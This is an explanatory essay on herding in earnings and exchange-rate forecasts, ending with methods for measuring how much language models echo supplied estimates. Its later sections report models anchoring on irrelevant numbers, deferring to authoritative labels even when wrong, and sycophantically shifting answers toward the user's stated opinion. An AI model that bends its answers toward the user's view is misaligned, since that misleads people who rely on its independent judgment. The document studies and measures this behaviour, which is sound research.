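The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website founded in 2011 where anyone can forecast company earnings. About a third of its forecasters were finance professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in other industries. Before forecasting, a user could open a page showing the company's past earnings, the Wall Street consensus, the current Estimize consensus and every individual forecast on the site. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used records of which pages each user had viewed to separate forecasts made before seeing this page from those made after.

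Da and Huang (2015), in a working paper with the same title, modeled such a site. Each user has an independent and equally good signal about earnings. The first user reports that signal, and every later user reports a weighted average of their own signal and the mean of all earlier forecasts. They proved that deferring makes the individual forecasts more accurate but makes the final consensus less accurate than a plain average of the signals. The first user's signal affects every later forecast through the running mean, so early signals get more weight than late ones, and unequal weights on equally good signals always increase the error.

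If each later user gives half the weight to the running mean of earlier estimates, the first of three users accounts for 62.5 percent of the final consensus instead of a third. With 20 users, the first still accounts for 25 percent instead of an equal share of 5. If each signal has a typical error of 10 cents, the consensus of 20 errs by about 3.1 cents, compared with 2.2 for the plain average of the signals. These users had no outside consensus to copy, so the loss of accuracy comes only from the weight they gave to each other's estimates.

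#### What the viewing records showed

The records covered 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings releases from March 2012 to March 2015. Among forecasts of the same release, the error was about 0.7 cents smaller for those made after viewing the page, or about 0.3 cents smaller once Da and Huang allowed for differences between individual users. But they estimated that the consensus would be 3.8 cents less accurate if everyone had viewed the page than if nobody had, a large difference given that the median consensus error was only 3 cents.

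They also split the forecasts of each release into those made with and without viewing, and averaged each group. The average of the forecasts made without viewing was closer to actual earnings 59 percent of the time. To explain how less accurate forecasts could have a more accurate average, Da and Huang use an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

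where diversity is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and their own mean. In the 20-advisor example this is 20 − 3.8 = 16.2 for the deferring advisors and 100 − 95 = 5 for the blind ones. On Estimize, the forecasts made after viewing had the smaller average squared error in 54 percent of releases, but they were also the less diverse group in 59 percent, and the second effect was larger.

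Late forecasts were also more likely to miss in the same direction as the early ones when more of the late forecasters had viewed the page. Users deferred more when the page included forecasts by frequently viewed users. When those influential users forecast above the consensus while the company's stock was falling, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Users chose whether to look, and those who knew little about a company may have been the ones who looked. The comparison of averages also favored the forecasts made without looking, which were about 64 percent of the forecasts in a typical release, because a larger group has a more accurate average even if its members are no better.

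#### The randomized experiment

Da and Huang addressed both problems in an experiment with Estimize in the second and third quarters of 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site showed randomly chosen users a page without the Estimize consensus or anyone else's forecast. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one closest in time from a different user who could see the full page, and discarded pairs more than 24 hours apart. The pairing kept the two groups the same size for each release, and they used only the 103 releases with at least 15 pairs. The blind and open forecasters had similar track records.

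Individually, the open forecasts were slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents. They were also less spread out, with an 11 percent lower standard deviation. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the open ones in 62 of the 103 releases.

Da and Huang report a one-tailed p-value below 0.0001 for this result in both the working paper and the published article, but a simple binomial test gives about 0.024. That is the chance that the blind average would win at least 62 of 103 releases if the two averages were equally good. They also repeated each comparison with one user left out at a time, and the blind average then won clearly in 58 releases and lost clearly in 38. This shows that single users seldom decided the outcome, but the sample is still only 103 releases. The result is fairly good evidence that blind forecasts have a better average, though much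 weaker than the reported p-value implies.

The blind users could still see the Wall Street consensus, so the experiment measured only the effect of hiding other Estimize users' estimates. Hiding both might have revealed a larger difference, or might have produced some very uninformed forecasts. Da and Huang kept the Wall Street figure on the page partly to prevent such forecasts.

In the pilot, which covered 13 of the 103 releases, users could see the full page right after submitting a blind forecast and then revise their forecast. They moved about 53 percent of the way to the Estimize consensus. That figure is based on 104 of the roughly 500 pilot forecasts and may describe only users who revised. The average of the original blind forecasts was more accurate than the average after revision for 10 companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one.

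The count of 10 out of 13 makes the benefit look larger than it was. Most of the wins were by less than half a cent, while one of the two losses, on the drug company Gilead, was by almost 3 cents. Across all 13 companies, the blind and revised averages had practically the same total error, about $2.98 each. More than half of that came from Goldman Sachs, whose earnings both averages underestimated by about $1.67, an error that blind forecasting couldn't correct.

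Da and Huang call their finding herding, by which they mean giving any weight to other people's estimates. Their regressions suggest that even users who had viewed the page gave their own evidence more weight than was efficient. As with the 20 advisors, the consensus could become less accurate even though nobody deferred more than was best for their own accuracy.

The pilot persuaded Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other users' forecasts until a user submits one. When it announced the change, the company told users that their own estimates might be less accurate than their peers' average but would still help build a better consensus. For the same 1,641 stocks, the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's 56.7 percent of the time before the experiment and 64.1 percent of the time after the switch. The gain was smaller, and not statistically clear, for companies with more than 30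 forecasts. Comparing two periods can't rule out the effects of other changes on the site or on Wall Street, but the gain is in the same direction as the randomized experiment's result.

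## How have economists tested whether analysts herd?

Economists who study brokerage analysts can't hide the consensus from them to collect blind estimates, as Estimize could with some of its users. These economists can see an analyst's published forecast f, the consensus c and, later, the actual earnings z, but never the blind estimate y. They therefore have to infer from f, c and z whether the analyst gave her own evidence too little weight. Most of their tests suggest that analysts give their own evidence too much weight, but random noise in the forecasts can produce the same result.

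### Why agreement proves little

Analysts' forecasts for a company usually lie close together. They would cluster even if no analyst looked at anyone else's forecast, because analysts read the same filings and hear the same announcements. Many studies have nonetheless taken clustering as a sign of herding. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls clustering that comes from shared information "spurious" herding and points out that studies of clustering can't distinguish it from real herding.

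Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, tested for herding by dividing the typical forecast error by the typical spread among analysts, which they called the "herding ratio". They used forecasts of annual earnings for about 2,800 companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. The ratio was about 7 for companies in the European Union, 10 for large American companies in the S&P index, and 20 for British and Japanese ones. They argued that independent analysts would disagree with each other about as much as they missed the truth, so only copying could explain such high ratios.

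High ratios are compatible with herding, but they can also arise without it. Suppose that unforeseeable events, such as a factory fire, typically change earnings by 10 cents a share after the analysts have published, and that each analyst makes a separate error of 1 cent in reading the accounts. The ratio is then about 10, although nobody has copied anyone. Guedj and Bouchaud partly anticipated this objection, replying that such large errors show the information was ambiguous, and that independent analysts should have read ambiguous information in different ways. But clear information can still leave out next year's events. A year ahead, the analysts were no more accurate than a forecast that repeated last year's earnings, as one would expect if most of the error came from unforeseeable events.

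Other studies measure how far each analyst's forecast is from the consensus and treat those who stay close as herders. But this distance is k times the gap between y and c, so it depends on skill as well as herding. Suppose the consensus has a typical error of 5 cents, and two analysts have errors independent of it. The first has a blind error of 5 cents and an efficient weight of 0.5, but she herds and uses 0.4. The second has a blind error of 10 cents and an efficient weight of 0.2, but he exaggerates and uses 0.24. Her forecasts are typically 2.8 cents from the consensus and his are 2.7 cents away, so the herder appears bolder. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, found the same problem in real data. Better analysts were farther from the consensus than weaker ones, even though they overweighted their own evidence less.

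### The Chen–Jiang regression

If an analyst weighs her evidence efficiently, nothing she knew when she made the forecast can predict her error. Chen and Jiang turned this principle into a test that doesn't require y:

1. The forecast is f = ky + (1 − k)c, so its distance from the consensus is f − c = k(y − c).
2. The most accurate forecast would have been hy + (1 − h)c, at a distance of h(y − c) from the consensus.
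3. The analyst therefore went too far by (k − h)(y − c). Since y − c equals (f − c)/k, this is the same as (1 − h/k)(f − c).
4. The most accurate forecast also has an error, but that error is unrelated to y − c. If it were related, a different weight would have been more accurate.

On average, then, f − z = (1 − h/k)(f − c). An economist can plot the errors of many forecasts against their distances from the consensus and fit a line. The line's slope, 1 − h/k, is negative if the analyst herds, zero if the analyst weighs evidence efficiently, and positive if the analyst anti-herds.

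In the running example, the blind estimate is $2.40, the consensus is $2.00, and the efficient weight is 0.2, so the best forecast is $2.08.

| Own weight k | Forecast | Distance from consensus | Distance past $2.08 | Slope 1 − h/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.04 | 4 cents | −4 cents | −1 |
| 0.2 | $2.08 | 8 cents | 0 cents | 0 |
| 0.4 | $2.16 | 16 cents | 8 cents | 0.5 |
| 1 | $2.40 | 40 cents | 32 cents | 0.8 |

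The scale is asymmetric, since an analyst who uses half the efficient weight has a slope of −1, while one who uses twice the efficient weight has a slope of 0.5. The ratio k/h = 1/(1 − slope) is easier to interpret. The slope is undefined for an analyst who copies the consensus exactly, because her forecasts never deviate from it.

Shared information makes the measures of clustering unreliable, but it does not invalidate this test. Chen and Jiang assume independent errors, but the fourth step holds for any error correlation, provided that h is the efficient weight for that correlation. With blind errors of 10 cents, consensus errors of 5 cents and an error correlation of 0.25, the efficient weight is 0.125. An analyst who uses a weight of 0.25 then has a slope of 1 − 0.125/0.25 = 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the efficient weight is zero and the slope is 1 for every positive own weight, because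 any move away from the consensus adds only error.

The slope gives only the ratio of the two weights. A slope of 0.5 could come from an analyst who uses a weight of 0.4 when 0.2 is efficient, or from one who uses 0.25 when 0.125 is efficient. Economists need a separate estimate of h to find out how far an analyst moved.

#### What brokerage analysts do

Chen and Jiang applied the test to nearly 1.4 million earnings forecasts by 5,306 analysts from 1985 to 2001. For each forecast, they built a consensus from the forecasts that other analysts had issued at least a day earlier, with more weight on recent ones. The overall slope was 0.19, which means analysts gave their own evidence about 1.2 times the efficient weight.

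That average combines very different slopes for good and bad news, 0.75 for forecasts above the consensus and −0.14 for forecasts below it. Chen and Jiang describe the first as overweighting by 75 percent, but by their formula it means four times the efficient weight. The second means about 12 percent less than the efficient weight. A constant optimistic bias would not produce this pattern, because adding the same amount to every forecast moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

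Chen and Jiang also needed a measure of skill that doesn't depend on boldness, so they used the share of an analyst's forecasts that fall on the same side of the consensus as the actual earnings. A forecast 4 cents above the consensus counts the same as one 40 cents above. In the running example, the share is about 65 percent if the errors are normally distributed and average zero, even though the analyst's blind error is twice that of the consensus. With an error correlation of 0.5, it would be 50 percent, the same as guessing. A share above half therefore shows that the analyst knows something the consensus doesn't include, even if her forecasts stay close to it.

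In 2001, the economist Eric Zitzewitz expressed the same relation as an exaggeration factor, k/h. He found that brokerage analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus by a factor of about 2.4 on average. If such an analyst forecasts earnings 10 cents above the consensus, the best estimate is that they will be only about 4 cents above it. Chen and Jiang's overall slope also implies exaggeration, but by a much smaller factor. Zitzewitz also found that the most informative tenth of analysts supplied about six times as much new information as the bottom 40 percent.

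#### What Estimize users did

Da and Huang ran the Chen–Jiang regression on the forecasts from their randomized experiment. The slope was 0.735 for the blind forecasts and 0.459 for the open ones. The blind users therefore gave their own evidence about 3.8 times the efficient weight, and the open users gave theirs about 1.8 times.

One can go further here than with brokerage analysts, because a blind user can't give any weight to a consensus she hasn't seen. She puts a weight of 1 on her own judgment, so her slope is 1 − h, and the efficient weight is about 0.27. Random assignment should have made the open users similar. If the same efficient weight applied to them, they put a weight of about 0.49 on their own judgment. That is close to the 0.47 implied by the pilot, in which users who revised their forecasts moved about 53 percent of the way to the consensus.

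Seeing the consensus halved the weight users put on their own information, but that weight was still well above the efficient level, so even the open users were anti-herding.

### Counting how often forecasts overshoot

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, proposed a test that counts how often forecasts are too high or too low instead of fitting a line. Suppose an analyst's estimate is the number she thinks earnings are equally likely to exceed or fall below. If she judges well and publishes that estimate, it will be too high half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. If she herds, she might estimate $2.08 but publish $2.04 because the consensus is $2.00. Her published forecast will then be too low more often than too high.

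The Bernhardt statistic is the average of the share of above-consensus forecasts that are higher than actual earnings and the share of below-consensus forecasts that are lower. A value under one half indicates herding, and a value over it indicates anti-herding.

With normally distributed errors, the analyst in the running example would score 42 percent at an own weight of 0.1, 50 percent at 0.2 and 65 percent at 0.4. Even if she barely moved from the consensus, her score would not fall below about 35 percent. The statistic is less sensitive than the slope to extreme herding, but a few very large errors can't dominate it.

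Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to withstand five problems that had troubled earlier work:

- Analysts may share information. This makes their forecasts similar, but it doesn't make any one of them more likely to be too high than too low.
- An unexpected event may hit a whole industry. If earnings collapse, nearly all forecasts turn out too high, which raises the first share and lowers the second, so the average changes little.
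- News arrives between forecasts. A late forecast may lie far from an old consensus for good reason, and it will still be too high only half the time.
- Analysts may be forecasting a slightly different earnings figure from the one in the economist's database, for example one that leaves out one-off costs. A constant difference cancels in the same way as an industry shock.
- Analysts may be generally optimistic or pessimistic, which also cancels.

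Chen and Jiang's data show why the averaging matters. Forecasts above the consensus exceeded actual earnings 67.4 percent of the time, while those below it fell short only 41.2 percent of the time. General optimism would produce both figures, even though separately they look like strong anti-herding above the consensus and herding below it. Their average is 54.3 percent, which points to mild anti-herding. Chen and Jiang pooled all the forecasts instead and got 50.6 percent, and they considered the difference from 50 percent negligible. The pooled figure is lower because nearly two thirds of the forecasts were below the consensus, so the effects of optimism didn't cancel out.

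Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Aretz, Naujoks and colleagues (2009), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, used the same statistic and got the same result for German analysts. The anti-herding was stronger where more analysts competed. It appeared even in forecasts for companies on the Neuer Markt, a German stock market segment for young growth companies, during the technology bubble around 2000, when popular accounts described analysts as following one another.

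### Reputation can push analysts either way

Scharfstein and Stein gave the classic explanation for why a competent analyst might herd on purpose. In their 1990 model, employers can't observe ability directly. Able people tend to reach the same conclusion because they pick up real information, while weak ones pick up noise. When two colleagues disagree, employers therefore infer that at least one of them is probably weak, so an analyst may be safer agreeing even against their own evidence. Later theorists showed that concern for reputation can cause herding even if able people are no more likely to agree with each other than weak people are.

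Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon looked for this motive in analysts' careers. In 2000 they reported that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts that were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. The job losses show that they had a reason to herd. Their closeness to the consensus is weaker evidence that they did, because analysts with less information of their own should stay closer anyway.

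Analysts can also improve their reputations by exaggerating. Able analysts' forecasts are farther from the consensus on average, so a weak analyst can imitate them by overstating every difference from it. Brokerages have a reason to encourage this because they earn commissions when clients trade, and a surprising forecast gives clients a reason to trade.

Chen and Jiang found several signs that analysts exaggerate deliberately. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able ones overweighted their own evidence more. Chen and Jiang argue that overconfidence alone would not explain this, because overconfident analysts judge themselves by their track record and don't know their true ability. Analysts also overweighted good news more in heavily traded stocks. They did the same when their bank went on to underwrite the company's securities within two years, but not when it had done so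 in the previous two. Chen and Jiang acknowledge that the optimism may have helped to win the business even if the analyst didn't intend it to.

Chen and Jiang's evidence on timing is less convincing. Two years before an earnings release, forecasts above the consensus were too high about 80 percent of the time, and forecasts below it were too low only about 25 percent of the time. Both shares moved to about 50 percent in the last month. They suggest that analysts weigh evidence more carefully when investors are about to check the result. But the two early shares average only about 53 percent, so most of the change looks like analysts becoming less optimistic. Guedj and Bouchaud found such a decline directly, with the average upward bias in their data falling from about 60 percent of earnings a year ahead to 10 percent a month ahead.

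Analysts can influence each other without herding. In *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, Cohn and Juergens (2014) separated this influence from the effect of news that reaches both analysts. They estimated that when one analyst issues a forecast a cent above another's, the other raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. Influence of that size may well be efficient. More reputable analysts had more influence, but Cohn and Juergens found no evidence that career concerns drive herding or anti-herding.

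In *Who Herds?*, Huang, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) estimate that more than 60 percent of analysts herd toward the consensus, which is the clearest conflict with the anti-herding results. They model an analyst who wants her forecast to be both accurate and close to other analysts' forecasts, and infer how far she moved from her real belief. Correcting the forecasts for this movement made them less biased, and the estimates helped predict analysts' later herding and accuracy.

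The findings may conflict partly because one approach counts analysts and the other averages forecasts. Suppose the efficient weight is 0.2, and 60 percent of analysts use 0.15 while the rest use 0.5. Most analysts herd, but a Chen–Jiang regression on all their forecasts would give a slope of about 0.49, which indicates strong anti-herding. The analysts who use 0.5 dominate the result because their forecasts lie much farther from the consensus.

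Huang and colleagues may also misestimate what analysts believed. One of their two measures uses actual earnings plus a random error in place of the analyst's belief. In the running example, an analyst who weighs evidence efficiently moves on average only a fifth of the way from the consensus to the actual earnings, because her evidence is unreliable. Researchers who assume she believed something close to the actual figure could mistake this caution for herding. The second measure leaves out the random error and allows for overlapping information, but it may have the same problem.

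### Opposite answers from the same exchange-rate forecasts

A *revision-based* test checks whether forecasters who were above the consensus later lower their forecasts of the same event, and whether those who were below raise them. If they do, the slope of their revisions against their earlier deviations from the consensus is negative, which counts as herding under this test. The test can be run without knowing the event's outcome.

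Allayioti and Garratt ran both revision-based and error-based tests in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper. They tested each forecaster separately, using up to 30 years of monthly forecasts, mostly from banks, of nine currencies against the dollar.

The revision-based test found herding in 86 percent of cases when they compared each forecaster with the current consensus. When they used an older consensus that forecasters could certainly have seen, the figure fell to 44 percent. (The detailed results give slightly higher figures, 89 and 46 percent.)

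The error-based test, a version of the Chen–Jiang regression, found no clear evidence either way in about half the cases. The paper's text reports anti-herding in 31 percent of cases and herding in 18 percent, but its results for individual currencies average about 50 percent and 2 percent. The Bernhardt statistic was above one half for about 77 percent of forecasters, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance if nobody herded or exaggerated.

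Allayioti and Garratt conclude that there is little real herding in these forecasts. They suggest that currency strategists get more attention for being right alone than for being right with everyone else. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the strong evidence of herding in the revisions.

### Noise can imitate both herding and its opposite

Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, had already shown how such a contradiction can arise when no forecaster pays attention to the others. One cause is which consensus the test uses. Suppose forecasters are predicting inflation two quarters ahead, and each has an imperfect private hint about the coming quarter. A quarter later, the official figure for that quarter is public, so everyone drops their hints, and forecasts that the hints had pushed above or below the consensus move back toward it. In this model, a revision-based test that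 uses the current consensus gives a slope of exactly −1, which looks like extreme herding. When Allayioti and Garratt combined the forecasters for each currency, their slopes with the current consensus were between about −0.75 and −0.97.

Using an older consensus avoids that mistake, but random noise can still make an analyst appear to anti-herd. Suppose the analyst in the running example uses the efficient weight of 0.2, so her forecasts typically lie about 2.2 cents from the consensus. If rounding, haste or mood adds random noise of 2.2 cents to each forecast, half the variance in her distance from the consensus is noise, and all of that noise is error. Her Chen–Jiang slope is therefore 0.5, the same as if she had doubled the weight on her own evidence. Her Bernhardt statistic is 60 percent, which also indicates anti-herding.

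When an analyst revises her forecast, new noise replaces the old. If the old noise had made the forecast too high, the revision will on average lower it. A revision-based test then gives a slope of −0.5, which is interpreted as herding. The other kind of test indicates the opposite fault, though she has committed neither.

The exchange-rate data show this pattern, and those forecasts do appear to be very noisy. At horizons of up to six months, more than 90 percent of forecasters were less accurate than if they had assumed that the exchange rate would not change. Clements found similar signs in a long-running survey of American forecasters of inflation and economic growth. An error-based test pointed strongly to anti-herding, but he concluded that the results as a whole gave little evidence that forecasters were reacting to each other. He also examined a third kind of test, which noise alone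 doesn't bias, but which can still give wrong results if forecasters never learn the true past values of what they are predicting.

Noise can also hide real herding. An analyst who uses half the efficient weight should have a slope of −1, but if her forecasts also contain just 1.1 cents of noise, her slope is zero and she appears to weigh evidence perfectly. Independent noise only pushes the slope of an error-based test upward, so a negative slope is good evidence of herding, but a positive slope doesn't rule it out. The many findings of anti-herding among analysts are therefore less secure than they look, even though they come from several countries and millions of forecasts.

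Clements uses "noise" to mean anything that makes forecasts differ without making them more accurate, which includes deliberate exaggeration. A client who only wants to correct an analyst's forecast doesn't need to know whether the noise is random or deliberate. If the slope is 0.5, the best correction in either case is to move the forecast halfway back to the consensus. The difference does matter for understanding what the analyst was doing. Repetition would reveal it, because averaging many forecasts made from the same evidence removes random noise but not exaggeration. An analyst publishes only one forecast at a time, but a tester can ask a language model the same question a hundred times.

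## How can echoing be measured in a language model?

A tester can measure echoing in a language model directly by asking the same question with and without the supplied estimate, because the model doesn't remember its first answer when it gives the second. This is harder with people. Economists rarely see what an analyst would have estimated without knowing the consensus, and a person who is asked twice remembers the first answer and may stick to it.

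Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, was less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer. They asked the model a two-option question, then asked again with advice from another model. Gemma changed its answer in 13 percent of cases when the second prompt displayed the first answer, compared with 33 percent when the prompt hid it. Blind and exposed answers should therefore come from separate conversations.

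### The protocol

1. Ask the question many times without a supplied estimate and average the answers. This average is the blind estimate, y.
2. Ask it many more times with a supplied estimate chosen at random from a plausible range, and change nothing else in the prompt.
3. Average the exposed answers for each supplied number and plot these averages against the supplied numbers. The slope of the line is the pull.
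4. Use real consensus figures and known outcomes to find the efficient weight, and compare it with the model's own weight.

Suppose a model's answers average 40 when it answers blind, 55 when the supplied estimate is 60, and 70 when it is 80. Raising the supplied estimate by 20 raised the average answer by 15, so the pull is 15/20 = 0.75 and the own weight is 0.25. A line plotting answers against supplied estimates should also give 40 at a supplied estimate of 40, because an estimate that matches the model's blind answer should not change it. The line does so here, since 55 is three quarters of the way from 40 to 60. If the line misses that point, something other than the size of the supplied number has moved the answers.

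The supplied number has to be random because a real consensus and the model's blind estimate draw on the same company accounts, so they tend to be high for the same companies. The answer the model gives after seeing a real consensus would therefore rise and fall with it even if the model ignored it. A tester who doesn't want to invent an analyst's view can pick at random among real analysts' forecasts.

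Psychologists who study advice use a simpler measure, the *weight of advice*, which is (f − y)/(c − y) for a single question. It equals the pull, but it becomes erratic when the blind answer and the supplied number are close. If blind answers vary by 5 from run to run and the supplied number is 5 away from their average, one pair of runs can give almost any ratio, including a negative one. *Human aversion?* (2025) applies a related measure to a model that combines two advisers' predictions, and varies their order because models may favor whichever comes first.

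For ratings, echoing can be measured by comparing percentages of runs instead of fitting a line. If a model rates a company bullish in 90 percent of runs after a bullish analyst rating and in 40 percent after a bearish one, the analyst's rating makes a difference of 50 percentage points.

### The pull of a suggested price

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, is the closest published match to this protocol. They asked two models to price a premium T-shirt from a brief that listed its costs, target margin and competitors' prices. In 1,000 blind runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged $63.71 and GPT-5.4 Mini averaged $56.97. Cohen and Hage-Youssef then added one sentence attributing one of eight suggested prices to one of seven sources, and ran each combination 300 times.

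They report the average shift in dollars. Dividing it by the distance between the suggested price and the model's blind average gives the pull.

| Price suggested to Claude / GPT | Pull on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Pull on GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| $30 / $26 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| $52 / $47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| $78 / $70 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| $100 / $90 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| $160 / $160 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
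| $1,000 / $1,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The pull shrinks as the suggestion becomes less plausible, as it would for a sensible advisor. A single line fitted to all eight prices would therefore be meaningless, so the supplied numbers should stay within a range that a real source might give.

GPT-5.4 Mini's answers fit a steady pull of about 0.7 toward the suggested price, plus a small rise that came with any suggestion. A line through its answers at suggested prices of $47, $58 and $70 has a slope of 0.69 and passes about $2.50 above its blind average. Its average answer rose by $3.55 even when the suggested price was $58, the median of its blind answers. Such a rise would make the pull look stronger for high suggestions (0.88) than for low ones (0.45). Claude's line has a slope of 0.45 and passes almost exactly through its blind average.

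The T-shirt has no true price, so these figures can't show whether either model moved too far.

### Using outcomes to judge the pull

Random numbers can't settle that question either, because a random number deserves no weight. The tester needs real consensus figures (c), the model's blind estimates (y) and the outcomes (z) for many questions. The efficient weight on the blind estimate is the slope of the line fitted to z − c against y − c. If actual earnings are on average 5 cents above the consensus when the blind estimate is 10 cents above it, the efficient weight is 0.5. A model with a pull of 0.75 would then be herding, because its answer would be only 2.5 cents above the consensus. If earnings were on average only 2 cents above the consensus, the efficient weight would be 0.2, and the same model would be giving its own evidence slightly too much weight.

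This method gives both weights, while the analyst tests give only their ratio. It assumes that the model treats the random numbers like a real consensus, so they need the same label as a real consensus and a similar range.

The efficient weight also depends on how many answers the user collects. Suppose a single blind answer has a typical error of 10 cents, and averaging away the variation between runs reduces it to 8. If the consensus has an independent error of 5 cents, the efficient weight rises from 0.2 to 0.28. So if the tester measured the pull from averaged answers, they should estimate the efficient weight from averaged answers too.

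### Where the analyst tests break

A tester who knows the outcomes can also treat the model as an analyst and apply the Chen–Jiang regression or the Bernhardt statistic to the answers it gives when shown the consensus. Neither method works for a model that always copies the consensus, because its answers never deviate from it. The random-number method would give such a model a pull of 1.

Copying in only some runs is more misleading. Suppose the efficient weight is 0.2, and a model copies the consensus in 90 percent of runs and gives its blind estimate in the rest. Its average weight on its own estimate is 0.1, so on average it herds. But only the blind estimates deviate from the consensus, and their own weight is 1. A Chen–Jiang regression on single answers gives a slope of 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.8, which indicates strong anti-herding. If the tester first averages the runs for each question, the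 slope is 1 − 0.2/0.1 = −1, which correctly indicates herding.

Real models sometimes split this way. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef challenged Claude's first price with "Are you sure?" and a suggestion of $100 or $160, almost every reply either matched the suggestion exactly or stayed within $2 of the original price. A model can therefore have an average pull of one half without ever moving halfway, so testers should also look at the spread of answers.

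Averaging also reduces sampling noise, which looks like anti-herding in models as it does in analysts. Averaging 100 runs cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, which would lower the slope from 0.5 to 0.01 in the earlier example of a noisy analyst. With open models, a tester can avoid sampling altogether. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) computed the probability that six small models assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, and measured how the entire distribution moved.

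Averaging over repeats of an identical prompt doesn't remove errors caused by its wording. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) separated the effect of changing a prompt from random variation by comparing each changed prompt with an exact repeat of the original. When they relabeled the answer options on 50 questions, GPT-4o changed 11 answers, compared with four on the exact repeat. A tester should therefore average over several wordings as well as repeats.

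### Why agreement scores mislead

Many studies simply count how often the model's answer matches the supplied one. If analysts rate 80 percent of companies bullish, and a model that never sees their ratings answers at random but says "bullish" 80 percent of the time, the two will agree on 68 percent of companies. A model that always answers "bullish" will agree on 80 percent.

In the pricing experiment, 68 percent of Claude's answers were exactly $65 after McKinsey supposedly suggested that price, but so were 33 percent of its blind answers. If some runs copied the suggestion and the rest answered as they would have blind, the share that copied was (68 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 52 percent. Exact matching can also miss influence. When the suggestion was $70, GPT-5.4 Mini matched it only 7 percent of the time but came within $2 of it 85 percent of the time.

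Total scores can also hide changes that cancel out. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after Satla and Nagaraj relabeled the options, because five correct answers became wrong and five wrong ones became correct. A tester therefore has to compare answers question by question.

### Controls that separate the causes

A pull of 0.75 shows that the supplied number moved the answer, but the cause could be anchoring, deference to the source or a tendency to agree with the user. Testers can separate these causes by keeping the number the same and changing its description in the prompt.

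#### The same number labeled as random

If a number still pulls a model's answer towards it when the model has been told the number is random, that pull is anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked factual questions alongside figures that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. The figures were attributed to an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and to a "reliable reference source" in the other. Jhang's index divides the gap between the model's two answers by the gap between the two supplied figures, both on a logarithmic scale. If the figures are 67 and 150 and the answers are 80 and 120, the index is about 0.5.

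With the random label, the index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B therefore nearly copied numbers it should have ignored. Jhang excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash from the formal anchoring tests because they could already answer too many of the questions. A model that can already answer a question should ignore both figures, so this control is informative only on questions where the model is uncertain.

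Kumaran and colleagues used a similar control. They told Gemma how accurate the advising model was. On a two-option question, advice that is 50 percent accurate is no better than a guess, but Gemma still switched more often than not when such advice contradicted it, unless its initial confidence was above about 77 percent. They also ran a condition with the advice blanked out, to measure how often Gemma changed its answer without seeing any advice.

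#### One novice or many experts

A model that uses evidence should shift its answer more when the source is better. Between the two moderate prices in the T-shirt experiment, the pull on Claude was 0.30 when the source was an intern and 0.63 when it was McKinsey. The pull on GPT-5.4 Mini was 0.52 for the intern and 0.81 for McKinsey. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, likewise found that four models conformed more to answers from human experts than to the same answers from friends or other models, even when the experts were wrong. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that influence rises steadily with the endorser's expertise, whether the endorsement is correct or misleading.

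These results show that models respond to the label in the right direction, but not whether they respond by the right amount, because the right pull for an intern's price might be 0.05 or 0.5.

The number of sources needs more care, since five analysts should count as one source if four of them copied the fifth. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the effect of a majority from that of repetition by crediting a single table to two sources in one condition and printing the table twice in another. Repetition could overturn the models' usual preference for a credible source. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) removes the speakers and finds that an assertion repeated without any source can have as much influence as several distinct speakers. To show that a model counts independent opinions, a tester must therefore compare their effect with that of the same text repeated the same number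 of times.

#### The user's view or a third party's

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a probability under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. The difference between the last two probabilities isolates sycophancy.

For GPT-4o mini, the average effect of the stranger's opinion would raise a probability of 50 percent to about 58 percent, and the user's would raise it to about 60. Without the stranger condition, the whole 10-point rise would have looked like sycophancy, although four fifths of it appeared with a stranger's opinion. For Llama 3.2 3B, the stranger's opinion slightly lowered the probability while the user's raised it to about 63 percent, so almost all of that effect was sycophancy. These models are small or older, but the comparison works for any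 model.

#### Reasons without the number

A full test that separates the effect of an analyst's arguments from that of the rating needs four prompts: one with neither, one with the arguments alone, one with the rating alone, and one with both. If the model answers 40 with neither, 52 with the arguments alone and 55 with both, adding the rating to the arguments raised the answer by only 3.

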